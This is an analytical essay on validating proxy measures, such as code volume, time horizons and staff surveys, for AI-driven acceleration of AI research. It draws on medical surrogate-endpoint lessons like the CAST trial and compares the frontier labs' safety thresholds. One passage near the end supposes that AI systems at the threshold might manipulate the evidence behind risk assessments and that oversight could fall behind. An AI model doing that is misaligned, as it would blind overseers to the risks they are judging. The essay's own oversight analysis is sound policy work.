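# Validating proxy indicators of AI research acceleration before acting on them

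## Why a proxy has to be tested before it is trusted

A proxy is a quantity that people measure because the thing they care about is slow, expensive or hard to observe. Doctors track blood pressure, for example, because strokes take years to develop. Companies that build advanced AI now use proxies to judge whether AI has greatly sped up AI research, because some of their safety commitments take effect only once it has. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, includes such commitments in its voluntary safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). If AI progress accelerates dramatically and automated research is a likely reason, Anthropic plans to log and analyse all its critical development work, fund unconventional security projects and publish reports that at least one outside expert reviews.

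An AI company can quickly count the lines of code its models wrote this week, or the share of tasks they completed on a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems). It is much harder to tell, even from the inside, whether capability is advancing faster than it would have without AI's help. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, saw extensive internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Much of that evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained significantly uncertain about what it showed overall.

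The outcome is a large, AI-caused rise in the pace of AI capability progress, which the safety commitment is meant to catch. The proxy is an indicator used in its place. A trigger is a stated level of the proxy or the outcome at which a company or government must act. A treatment effect is the difference an intervention makes, which researchers find by comparing people who had it with similar people who did not. In AI research, the intervention might be access to an AI assistant, or to a newer model in place of an older one. Every intervention has one effect on the proxy and another on the outcome, and the proxy can mislead when these effects diverge.

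Medical statisticians have worked on that trouble for about forty years. They call the outcome a true endpoint and the proxy a surrogate endpoint.

### Surrogate endpoints and the CAST trial

Surrogates are attractive because they can make trials smaller and shorter. *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* (DeMets, Psaty and Fleming) explains that many factors besides the treatment influence how long a patient lives. These dilute the treatment effect, so a trial must be large to detect it. Suppose a drug cuts deaths over a year from 3% to 2%. At the usual statistical settings (5% significance, 80% power), a trial needs roughly 3,800 patients in each arm to show it. A drug's effect on a laboratory measurement can show up in far fewer patients and within weeks. *Proxy Praxis* (Institute for Progress, 2025) puts the cost of each additional year of a clinical trial at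 up to hundreds of millions of dollars.

The best-known warning comes from cardiology. Many heart attack survivors have ventricular premature beats, which are early extra contractions of the heart's main pumping chambers, and survivors who have them are more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs suppress these beats, so doctors assumed the drugs would also prevent deaths. *Biomarkers and surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (Fleming and Powers, 2012) reports that more than a quarter of a million Americans a year received encainide or flecainide on this assumption before anyone had checked whether the drugs kept people alive.

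The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing premature heartbeats with drugs reduced deaths after a heart attack. Twenty-seven clinical centres began enrolment in June 1987 and planned to recruit 4,400 patients, according to Veeva's registry entry, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*. The patients had survived a heart attack, had at least six premature beats an hour, and felt few or no symptoms. Doctors first gave each patient the study drugs openly and used a portable heart monitor to see whether the premature beats subsided. They then randomised only the patients who responded to either drug or placebo. By 30 March 1989 the centres had recruited 2,309 people, of whom 1,727 (75%) had responded and been randomised: 1,455 to encainide, flecainide or placebo, and 272 to a third drug, moricizine, or placebo.

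This was about as favourable a test as the proxy could have had, because each patient given a drug in the randomised phase had already taken it and had fewer premature beats as a result. After an average of ten months of follow-up, patients on encainide and flecainide were dying at more than twice the rate of those on placebo. The first two rows below come from the *Preliminary report* (1989), and the last comes from NEJM Journal Watch's summary of the final analysis.

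| Count | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo | Ratio of risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths from arrhythmia and non-fatal cardiac arrests, 1989 | 33 of 730 (4.5%) | 9 of 725 (1.2%) | 3.6 (95% interval 1.7 to 8.5) |
| All deaths, 1989 | 56 of 730 (7.7%) | 22 of 725 (3.0%) | 2.5 (95% interval 1.6 to 4.5) |
| All deaths, final analysis | 63 of 755 (8.3%) | 26 of 743 (3.5%) | 2.4 |

The final figures amount to about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. (Fleming and Powers, like DeMets and colleagues, write that the drugs "tripled" the death rate, which is a little more than the trial's own count of all deaths supports.) Arrhythmia, the cause of death that suppression was supposed to prevent, accounted for 27 of the 37 extra deaths in the final count (43 arrhythmia deaths on the drugs against 16 on placebo).

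The investigators stopped the two drugs in April 1989 and continued with moricizine in a second trial, CAST-II. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes how they changed the protocol to enrol higher-risk patients, who were 4 to 90 days past a heart attack and had weaker hearts, and some of whom had more serious arrhythmias. They also allowed a higher dose and added a placebo to the early dose-finding phase. The placebo mattered because the excess deaths on moricizine came in the first two weeks of exposure. They ended this trial early too, in August 1991, partly because they saw little chance of long-term benefit. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (2010) counts 49 deaths or cardiac arrests from arrhythmia on moricizine in the long-term phase, against 42 on placebo, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.40).

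### Why correlation is not enough

Doctors turned to these drugs because patients with premature beats died more often, and that correlation was real. In *Surrogate end points in clinical trials*, Fleming and DeMets (1996) stated the general lesson as "a correlate does not a surrogate make", a phrase later writers keep repeating.

Their argument runs on causal paths. In the favourable case there is a single chain. The disease changes the proxy, the proxy (or whatever it directly reflects) changes the outcome, and the treatment acts on the disease at the start of the chain. Whatever the treatment does to the proxy then carries through. The chain can fail in several ways, and Fleming and Powers supply a medical case for each:

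- Disease → proxy, and separately disease → outcome. The proxy lies on a side branch. Pregnant women with HIV who have low counts of CD4 immune cells more often pass the virus to their infants, because a high viral load drives both. A drug that raised the CD4 count late in pregnancy and left the viral load alone would protect no infant.
- Disease → outcome by several chains, with the proxy on only one of them. In a Swedish trial of whooping-cough vaccines, one vaccine produced the stronger response on two leading antibody measures, yet it cut cases by 58% while its rival cut them by 85%. The rival probably worked through further immune responses that neither measure picked up.
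- Treatment → outcome by a chain that bypasses the proxy. Interferon reduced serious infections by 70% in patients with chronic granulomatous disease, an inherited immune disorder, with no detectable effect on how well their cells killed bacteria. The trial's designers had seriously considered bacterial killing as the main endpoint.
- Treatment → outcome through a side effect. Fleming and Powers put CAST here: the drugs suppressed the premature beats and probably did their harm by some other route.

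Even a strong correlation between a proxy and an outcome does not show that raising the proxy will improve the outcome. The Normal Hematocrit Trial compared a standard and a high dose of a drug that boosts red blood cells in 1,233 patients with kidney failure. In both groups, patients with higher hematocrit, the share of blood volume that red cells occupy, died less often. With the groups pooled, each ten-point rise in hematocrit went with a 30% lower risk of death. Yet the high dose, which did raise hematocrit, also raised the rate of death or heart attack by 30%, probably in part by promoting blood clots.

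Baker and Kramer (2003), in *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make*, pushed the point to its limit. Even if proxy and outcome lie exactly on a straight line within each arm of a trial, the proxy can point the wrong way, because the two arms may have different lines. One of their examples concerns adenomas, benign growths in the bowel that sometimes turn into cancer. If cancer arises only from adenomas, then

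cancer risk = (share of people with adenomas) × (chance that such a person's adenomas become cancer).

In an invented example, 40% of untreated people have adenomas and 5% of those people develop cancer, so the overall risk is 2%. A drug reduces the share with adenomas to 30%, but it prevents only harmless growths. The same number of people still develop cancer, so the risk among those with adenomas rises to 6.7% and the overall risk stays at 2%. The proxy has improved by a quarter without any change in the outcome. If the drug also makes the remaining growths more dangerous, so that 10% of people with adenomas develop cancer, the overall risk rises to 3% while the proxy still looks better.

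Baker and Kramer argue that a proxy can be trusted if the line relating it to the true outcome is the same with and without treatment, or if earlier experiments are good enough to predict both lines. Medical statisticians have built a family of tests on each condition, using data from a single trial for the first and from many trials for the second.

### A ranking of endpoints

How far to trust a measure therefore depends on the evidence behind it, and Fleming and Powers sort endpoints into four levels by that evidence. *The use of validated and nonvalidated surrogate endpoints*, a study of European drug approvals, presents these levels alongside a second scheme, by Ciani and colleagues (2017), which specifies the kind of study each level of surrogate requires. The two schemes combine as follows.

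| Level | What the measure is | Evidence that links it to the outcome | Medical examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The true outcome | None needed | Death; stroke; a fracture with symptoms |
| 2 | A validated surrogate, for one disease setting and one class of treatment | Randomised trials in which changes in the surrogate go with matching changes in the outcome | Blood pressure, for several classes of drug |
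| 3 | An unvalidated surrogate that is "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit" | A consistent association in observational studies | Large, lasting falls in viral load, in some HIV treatment |
| 4 | A correlate that reflects biological activity | A plausible mechanism | CD4 count; hematocrit; fever in pneumonia |

Reaching Level 2 takes a lot of evidence. When experts made the case for blood pressure as a proxy to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 2005, they drew on trials with about 500,000 patients in all, partly because they had to do so separately for each class of drug. Even then, effects on blood pressure predicted effects on stroke very well, on heart attacks less well, and on heart failure poorly.

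Medicine does not always follow its own ranking. The Institute for Progress cites a 2024 review of 37 surrogate markers used in trials for chronic diseases other than cancer. The reviewers found no published meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of many trials) linking effects on the marker to effects on patients for 22 of them. Of the other 15, three showed consistently strong links. Validating a marker properly can also take many years. The effort to qualify bone density as a surrogate in osteoporosis trials began in 2013 and succeeded in December 2025, even though the trial data already existed at the start.

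On this scale, a count of AI-written lines of code starts at level 4. The count clearly reflects activity, and more code could plausibly lead to faster progress, but most drug proxies that later failed also had that much support.

### Monitoring a state and inferring a cause

Whether level 4 is good enough depends on what the measure is for. Fleming and Powers point out that a doctor diagnosing a disease or judging a patient's likely outcome can use anything that correlates reliably with the answer. Prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein in the blood, helps with both in prostate cancer, although the tumour does the harm and PSA does none. Correlation is not enough when a proxy is used to infer what an intervention caused rather than to monitor a state, because a drug, for example, might lower PSA without affecting the tumour.

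AI triggers are mostly used to monitor whether a laboratory has reached a certain condition, such as twice its former pace of progress, rather than to decide whether to approve a treatment. But they usually also involve a claim about cause. Under Anthropic's policy, a doubling counts only if automated research could plausibly account for a substantial part of it, rather than, say, more staff or more computing power.

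A mere correlate would be enough for monitoring if the correlation held steady, but AI assistance acts directly on several of the proxies. When people wrote all the code, a laboratory that produced twice as much of it was probably getting more research done. Once models can write code with little human effort, the same doubling may consist largely of code that nobody would have bothered to write before. This is the adenoma example in reverse, with a change in both the count and the mix behind it. A commenter on Thomas Kwa's 2026 post about what Anthropic's rising code output implies for its researchers' productivity reports that their team can now test more product ideas, and more quickly, but finds good ones about as often as before. So even a trigger used only for monitoring keeps much of the surrogate problem, because the influence it is supposed to detect also changes the proxy directly.

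In other respects the medical analogy is loose. CAST randomised 1,727 patients, whereas a trigger concerns a handful of laboratories, with no comparable laboratory working without AI to serve as a control. Experimenters can randomise individual researchers or tasks to work with or without AI, but this measures how much more one person gets done, and a further argument is needed to infer the pace of a whole laboratory. The treatment also keeps changing. DeMets and colleagues warn that a surrogate validated for one class of drug may fail for the next, and sometimes for another drug in the same class. AI laboratories replace their models every few months, and it is unclear whether a model that designs experiments belongs to the same class as one that completes lines of code.

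Drug regulators also worry mainly about a proxy that improves when the patient does not, whereas the designer of a safety trigger worries mainly about missing an outcome because the proxy has not moved. The interferon trial is therefore a more relevant warning than CAST. If its designers had relied on bacterial killing, they would have missed a 70% fall in infections. A measure of code output could similarly miss acceleration in a laboratory whose models mainly improve the choice of experiments, since research might speed up without more code being written.

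A warning may already have been missed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

A drug regulator validating a proxy asks whether an effect on the proxy reliably means an effect on the outcome. For a proxy that triggers action, it is more urgent to know whether a large effect on the outcome would reliably show up in the proxy. A measure that fails the regulator's test can still be a usable alarm, although it will raise false alarms, which do harm of their own. Code volume may turn out to be such a measure.

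### Validity and surrogacy in AI evaluation so far

Researchers have begun to apply similar thinking to AI, mostly by drawing on validity theory, which was developed in psychological and educational testing to judge whether a test score supports a given interpretation. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025) adapts the theory to AI evaluation. It distinguishes a criterion, which researchers can measure directly, from a construct, an abstract quality such as mathematical reasoning that they can only measure through indicators. A model's success on Mathematical Olympiad problems is fair evidence that it can solve textbook linear algebra, but much weaker evidence that it reasons like a human expert. The further a claim goes beyond what was measured, the more evidence it needs.

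Salaudeen and colleagues list five kinds of validity to check. For a benchmark that stands in for research ability, the questions would roughly be whether the tasks cover the work that research involves (content), whether scores agree with or predict some accepted standard (criterion), whether they reflect research ability and nothing else (construct), whether they hold up outside the test setting (external), and what happens once people act on them (consequential). The last already matters legally, since Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act names benchmarks among the indicators for classifying models by systemic risk. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025) simplifies the framework for policymakers to what someone claims, what they tested, and whether the two match. Salaudeen and colleagues say that no single checklist settles validity. The framework helps find the weak step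 in an argument but doesn't set a threshold for how weak is too weak.

*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses a study in which language models identified medical conditions correctly 95% of the time on a benchmark, while members of the public using the models managed 34%, no better than people without them. Replacing the doctors' questions with patients' own wording lowered the benchmark score to 83%, and letting the conversation run over several turns lowered it to 64%. A better benchmark could have revealed those 31 points. The remaining 30 depended on what people did with the advice, which no benchmark measures. This split comes from one study and, as Raman and colleagues say, need not generalise. But the second part of the gap is the one that matters for triggers, because testing whether a proxy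 tracks its outcome requires data on the outcome.

Work that borrows directly from medical surrogacy is newer, and there is less of it. Surrogate Science, a project that promotes the study of proxies across fields, lists several surrogacy problems in AI, including the use of language models as judges in place of people and the use of a model's written reasoning as a guide to its internal computation. This is a research programme and has no results for AI yet. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) uses the cross-trial method, which compares effects on the proxy with effects on the outcome over a set of experiments, to examine when a developer can release a change to a language-model system on offline tests alone. Product teams can run that kind of experiment repeatedly. None of this work takes the pace of a laboratory's research as its outcome, and few experiments are available for that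 outcome.

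## Stating the outcome the trigger is meant to catch

Whether a proxy passes a test depends on the outcome it is compared with. Blood pressure, for example, gave different results when tested against strokes and against heart failure. Suppose researchers at an AI company report in a survey that they now get twice as much done. The survey may be a decent guide to how much work each person finishes but a poor guide to how fast the company's models improve. Nobody can judge whether the survey is a valid proxy until the company decides which of these outcomes its trigger is meant to catch.

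Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), effective in February, set a threshold that a model crossed once the company judged that the model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Within weeks of publication, readers noticed that this could mean doubling either the pace at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic replied in April that it meant the pace of capability improvement.

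A hypothetical example shows how far apart the two meanings are. Suppose half of a laboratory's progress in a normal year comes from more computing power and half from better algorithms. AI then doubles each researcher's output, a researcher uplift of 2. Because experiments still have to wait for chips, algorithms improve only about 1.4 times as fast, while computing power grows as before. Overall progress is about 20% faster, a research speed-up of 1.2. The laboratory has crossed a threshold for researcher productivity but is far short of one for capabilities.

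### What a usable definition has to fix

A definition of the outcome must specify the quantity, the baseline period, the size of the change, how long the change must last, what share of it must be due to AI, and whose models count. Leaving any of these out can reverse a verdict.

A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) gives the example of a baseline year in which computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold "effective scaleup". Doubling the rate of progress means making two baseline years of progress in one, and because progress compounds, that is a scaleup of 9 × 9 = 81 times, not 18. AI researchers cannot make chips arrive sooner, at least at first, so computing power would still only triple. Algorithms would have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three baseline years of algorithmic progress, so AI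 would have to triple the pace of algorithmic progress to double the total pace.

The choice of baseline matters just as much. Suppose that before AI helped much with research, a capability index rose by 8 points a year on average and by 12 points a year in its best sustained stretch. If it now rises by 18 points a year, that is more than double the average pace but 50% faster than the best stretch. Using a fixed calendar period, such as 2018–2024, lets anyone check the baseline later. But a company that has since bought far more chips will progress faster than an old baseline even without help from AI.

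The pace of progress is noisy over short periods. If a model due in six months arrives in three, progress over that interval looks twice as fast. Requiring the change to last filters out such accidents, but progress continues during the wait, and the larger the acceleration, the more progress occurs. Seven months at five times the old pace adds up to nearly three years of progress at the old rate, while seven months at double the old pace adds up to 14 months.

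The remaining parts of the definition are AI's share and whose models count. AI's share is the hardest part to define, and two interpretations of it can lead to opposite conclusions. Whose models count matters most for a company that is behind, since it can improve very quickly by copying published methods while the world's best models advance no faster than before. A definition that covers only released models has a different weakness, because a laboratory may use its strongest model on its own research for months before anyone outside sees it.

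### How Anthropic revised its threshold

Until 2026, Anthropic's research threshold concerned what a model could do. In March 2025 the company split it into two levels, one for fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher and one for dramatically accelerating progress. By February 2026 Anthropic found it hard to rule out the entry-level threshold with confidence, and wrote that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Later versions of the threshold rely more on the pace of progress.

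Since version 3.1, there have been two ways to cross the threshold. The substitution test is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The acceleration test is met if Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions. This test also requires that automation could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and that the trend, if it continued, "could lead to even greater acceleration".

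The company presented version 3.1 mainly as a clarification, though it acknowledged "some substantive changes" in the changelog. One easily missed change is that the acceleration test now concerns progress itself, observed or expected, rather than what a model could do for progress. The word "expect" also leaves a role for proxies, because a company can observe past progress on an index but must forecast future progress from something else.

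Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective 8 July, made the acceleration test stricter in two ways. Progress must now be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions and the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three model generations. A continuing trend must also seem "likely" to bring further acceleration; previously, further acceleration only had to be possible. In the changelog, Anthropic explains that people had asked whether a constant or slowing pace would count if it estimated that progress would be far slower without AI. It decided that this would not count, because the slowdown from other causes might continue to cancel the gains from AI. Anthropic wants the threshold to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, but concedes that this has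 been difficult to define in testable terms.

Anthropic classes a model that crosses the threshold as "highly capable". The company promises logging, security projects and reviewed reports at this level. It also plans regular alignment assessments (checks on whether a model behaves as intended), which draw on study of the model's internal workings. It wants its own testers to become better at finding ways around its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them. If a risk report on such a model omits information that outside researchers would need to judge the risk, at least one external reviewer must see the fuller version, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days.

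Crossing the threshold does not by itself require a pause. Anthropic commits to delaying development in only two situations and otherwise keeps its discretion. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it delays as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such a case, it delays until its own protections match theirs. At this threshold, Anthropic also recommends that the whole industry have security strong enough to resist well-resourced states, but says it cannot promise to meet that standard alone.

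### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* sets two thresholds for AI self-improvement, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, measured against a 2024 baseline. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research. The sign of this would be either a superhuman research-scientist agent or a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Because High is defined by uplift to researchers and the second sign of Critical by the speed of research, a proxy validated for one may not work for the other. OpenAI does not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. For a Critical model, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

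That framework may soon be replaced. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company had begun a rewrite after its Astra model came close to the Critical level for cybersecurity. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed the model at Critical under the existing framework. At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* reported that the company was still working on a framework for its training practices. Version 2 is the wording to use for self-improvement, though a successor could change it.

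A forum post, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, objects that this threshold would trigger too late, after about three years' worth of progress. It also points out that OpenAI has not defined a generational improvement or "several months", and that self-improvement was the only tracked category in the safety report on GPT-5.5 with no external evaluators. These are fair complaints about missing parts of the definition. The post proposes halting when METR's 50% time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time, passes two months. That would be much easier to measure, but it replaces the outcome with a proxy, and somebody would still have to show that a two-month horizon coincides with a dangerous pace of progress.

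Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (April 2026) has separate levels for acceleration and automation. A model reaches the acceleration level if its use in AI development has sped up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates. It reaches the automation level if it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. The company's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* explains that the two would probably appear together, but that either one alone could raise some of the risks. The company was still using these levels in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026).

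Google DeepMind also sets "alert thresholds" below each level so that it can respond before a model gets there. At either level, the company must complete a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before it releases the model or puts it to high-risk internal use. It can continue developing the model without one. Google DeepMind recommends protecting the model's weights (its learned numbers) at security level 3 for acceleration and level 4 for automation, on a scale from the research organisation RAND. It considers level 4 worthwhile only if the whole industry adopts it.

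The three acceleration tests compare as follows.

| Part of the definition | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, Critical | Google DeepMind, acceleration level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Aggregate AI capabilities | A generation of model improvement | "AI progress" |
| Baseline | Expected rate and fastest sustained rate, both without significant AI help | 2024 | "Historical rates" |
| Size | 2 times | 5 times | "Substantially" |
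| Duration | None given | Several months | None given |
| AI's share | Plausibly a substantial part | The model causes the improvement | The acceleration results from the model's use |
| Whose models | Unclear | OpenAI's own, judging by its examples | Unclear |

None of the companies fills in every row. Google DeepMind leaves the most undefined, since it puts no number on "substantially". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the framework, criticises its reliance on internal judgement with little external accountability. A vague outcome makes that reliance worse, because an outsider who disagrees with the company's judgement has no fixed standard to cite.

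### Two readings of an AI-attributable doubling

People who talk about AI doubling the pace of progress may mean either of two things. On the total-pace reading, progress is twice as fast as it used to be and AI plausibly explains much of the rise. On the AI-alone reading, progress is twice as fast as it would be today if the laboratory had no AI. The two readings coincide if nothing else has changed since the baseline period, but usually a great deal has.

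The table shows three invented laboratories. Each improved by 10 index points a year before AI helped with research.

| Laboratory | Pace now | Pace now without AI | Rise on the old pace | AI's own multiple | Total-pace reading | AI-alone reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expanding | 20 | 14 | 2.0 | 1.4 | Doubled | Not doubled |
| Constrained | 12 | 6 | 1.2 | 2.0 | Not doubled | Doubled |
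| Runaway | 28 | 14 | 2.8 | 2.0 | Doubled | Doubled |

The expanding laboratory has hired people and bought chips, which alone would have raised its pace from 10 to 14 points a year. AI accounts for the rest of the increase. The constrained laboratory has run short of chips and easy ideas. Without AI, its progress would have slowed to 6 points a year, but AI has brought it back to slightly above the old rate.

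Read literally, version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy would count the constrained laboratory, because 12 points is double the 6 it could expect without AI. Version 3.4, the July revision, settles one of the two disagreements by excluding the laboratory, since 12 is far less than double the fastest earlier rate.

The expanding laboratory's pace is double the fastest earlier rate, but it must also be double "the rate we'd expect" without AI, and the policy doesn't specify whether that expectation includes the new staff and chips. If it does, the bar is 28 points and the laboratory falls well short, but if the expectation just extends the old trend, the bar is 20 points and the laboratory reaches it. The rest of the test favours the lower bar, because Anthropic separately asks whether AI, as opposed to extra staff or computing power, could explain a substantial part of the doubling. That question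 would be odd if the baseline already accounted for the extra staff and chips. Still, a careful reader could defend either figure, so it remains unclear whether the laboratory meets the test.

Even AI's share of the doubling depends on how it is counted. Without AI, the expanding laboratory's pace would drop from 20 to 14, so AI seems to account for 6 of the 10 extra points, or 60%. With AI but without the new staff and chips, the pace would be about 14.3, so AI seems to add only 4.3 points, or 43%. The two results differ because the causes multiply each other's effects. Both shares would probably count as "substantial", but a stricter definition, such as one requiring more than half, would have to specify the method of counting.

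The choice of reading also determines which evidence is useful. Randomised experiments on individual researchers can help estimate how much AI itself multiplies the pace of research. A capability index tracked over several years can show whether the total pace has doubled, but cannot separate AI's contribution from the effect of a large chip purchase.

Anthropic's reason for ignoring the constrained laboratory is sensible, since a pace that has barely moved is weak evidence of a runaway. But if the missing chips arrive and the pace without AI recovers from 6 to 10, AI's multiple of 2 will lift the total to 20 with no improvement in the models. A company that tracked only total pace would learn of the doubling after it happened, whereas one that also tracked AI's own multiple would have seen beforehand that it was possible. The total-pace reading is a reasonable basis for the full set of obligations,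 but the AI-alone reading would make a better early warning.

### Training compute as the legal proxy

Governments mostly avoid these difficulties by basing their rules on something they can count. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", and so to pose systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer can contest that presumption, and the European Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their threshold for frontier models at 10²⁶ operations.

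Training compute is a proxy here for capability, which is itself a proxy for the risk of severe harm. Compute is useful for this because a developer can estimate it before training begins and can't easily change it by tuning a model for a test. A compute threshold also spares small developers, who couldn't afford that much computing power.

A fixed training-compute threshold is a weak indicator of pace, though, because a model crosses it once, whether its developer's progress is speeding up or slowing down. Better algorithms also let developers reach the same capability with less compute. At Anthropic's illustrative rate of a threefold efficiency gain each year, a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, that reduction would take only one year. A fixed threshold would therefore become outdated soonest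 when research accelerates, which is the case the trigger is meant to catch. Training compute also excludes most of the computing power that a laboratory uses to run finished models as researchers, which is where the acceleration would come from.

The compute threshold works better as a way to decide which developers must publicly account for their risks. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they set and assess their own thresholds for catastrophic risk. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the companies' voluntary frameworks were a foundation for the European and American laws. OpenAI now keeps two documents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), introduced in May to show how its practices fit the Californian law and the EU's code of practice, depends on the legal compute thresholds, while its older Preparedness Framework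 does not. For research acceleration in particular, the law therefore leaves companies to define much of the outcome, and the gaps in their definitions remain.

### Whether to stop at pace

Faster capability progress matters mainly because of what it might lead to. Google DeepMind describes the danger as progress so fast that human oversight and governance struggle to respond in time. Anthropic worries that AI research alone could accelerate capabilities until every other threat on its list develops very quickly. A company measures capability progress with an index that merges many benchmark scores, so it observes the pace of the index. In medical terms, pace is itself a surrogate endpoint for the risk that development outruns oversight, and nobody has validated it.

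The reasons for defining the outcome by pace alone anyway are mostly practical. A company can compute its rate of progress with every new model. Oversight falling behind has no agreed unit, and the clearest evidence of it would be the sort of accident the trigger exists to prevent. How well governments can respond is also outside a company's control. If the trigger depended on that, the company would end up arguing about the speed of legislatures when it should be checking its own models.

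A given pace of AI progress is more dangerous when the people and institutions that have to keep up with it are slower. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. If the pace doubled, a six-month gap between reports would cover what used to be a year of progress. But if AI also halved the time needed to assess a model and the company reported twice as often, each report would cover no more progress than before.

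Oversight can also weaken while the pace of research stays the same. In the constrained laboratory, AI accounts for half of all progress, and the staff may understand less and less of what the AI does. Anthropic warns that AI systems at its threshold might do much of the research behind its risk assessments and might be able to manipulate the evidence. Yet its substitution test requires models that could replace the entire research staff, and Google DeepMind's automation level requires them to do all of a team's work. A laboratory whose models do most of the research at a steady pace could stay below both of these thresholds and both companies' acceleration tests.

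Pace is still the better working outcome for testing proxies, because a test needs an outcome that people can measure the same way each time. Companies could also record a few measures of oversight, such as the number of days between a model's first internal use and a finished risk assessment, or the share of AI-written code changes that a person reads before they take effect. With a few years of data on both, researchers could check whether oversight falls behind when pace rises.

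## Choosing the proxies and tracing how each leads to the outcome

AI would speed up a laboratory in steps. First, a model produces output such as a code change or experimental results. Part of that output becomes finished work that somebody uses. The finished work lets researchers get more done in a month (researcher uplift). They then find better algorithms and training methods sooner, so capabilities progress faster (the research speed-up). Some months later, a newly trained model has higher benchmark scores.

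AI output → finished work → researcher uplift → research speed-up → measured capability

Each common proxy measures one point on this chain or just before it. Anyone who treats a proxy as evidence of a speed-up is making assumptions about every link between that point and the outcome.

| Proxy | Place on the chain | Latest value | Main measurement error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Before the first step: what a model could do | At least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview, first half of 2026) | Too few long tasks to locate the figure |
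| Tests of research judgement | Before the first step | 64% on one test (April 2026); no useful results on another (November 2026) | Hand-picked cases and subjective scoring |
| Code volume | AI output | Over 45 times the 2024 level per engineer (third quarter of 2026) | Counts lines, whatever they are worth |
| Share of research led by AI | AI output | 26% (August 2026) | The developer's own models do the rating |
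| Staff surveys | Researcher uplift | 4 times (March 2026); about 12 times in informal reports (November 2026) | People misjudge their own gains |
| ECI and AECI | Measured capability | 174 on the ECI (November 2026) | Points may not be equal steps |

None of the six proxies directly measures finished work or AI's own contribution to the pace of progress, so people have to infer both from a neighbouring step.

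### What each proxy counts

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Its researchers timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, ran AI models on the same tasks, and fitted a curve to each model's results:

chance of success on a task of length t = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% horizon. A model with a 16-hour horizon may take minutes or all day to finish a task that takes a person 16 hours.

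Locating h requires some tasks that the model usually fails. Most tasks in METR's original suite took people a working day or less, so once a model succeeded at nearly all of them, the far end of the curve was largely guesswork. METR could give only a lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview, "at least" 16 hours. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes this figure and METR's comment that it was near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. Nobody could have used that suite to apply the two-month trigger that one critic of OpenAI's framework proposed.

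*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the earlier ones, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially. The new tasks let METR measure longer time horizons, but any error in its estimates of human time carries over into those measurements.

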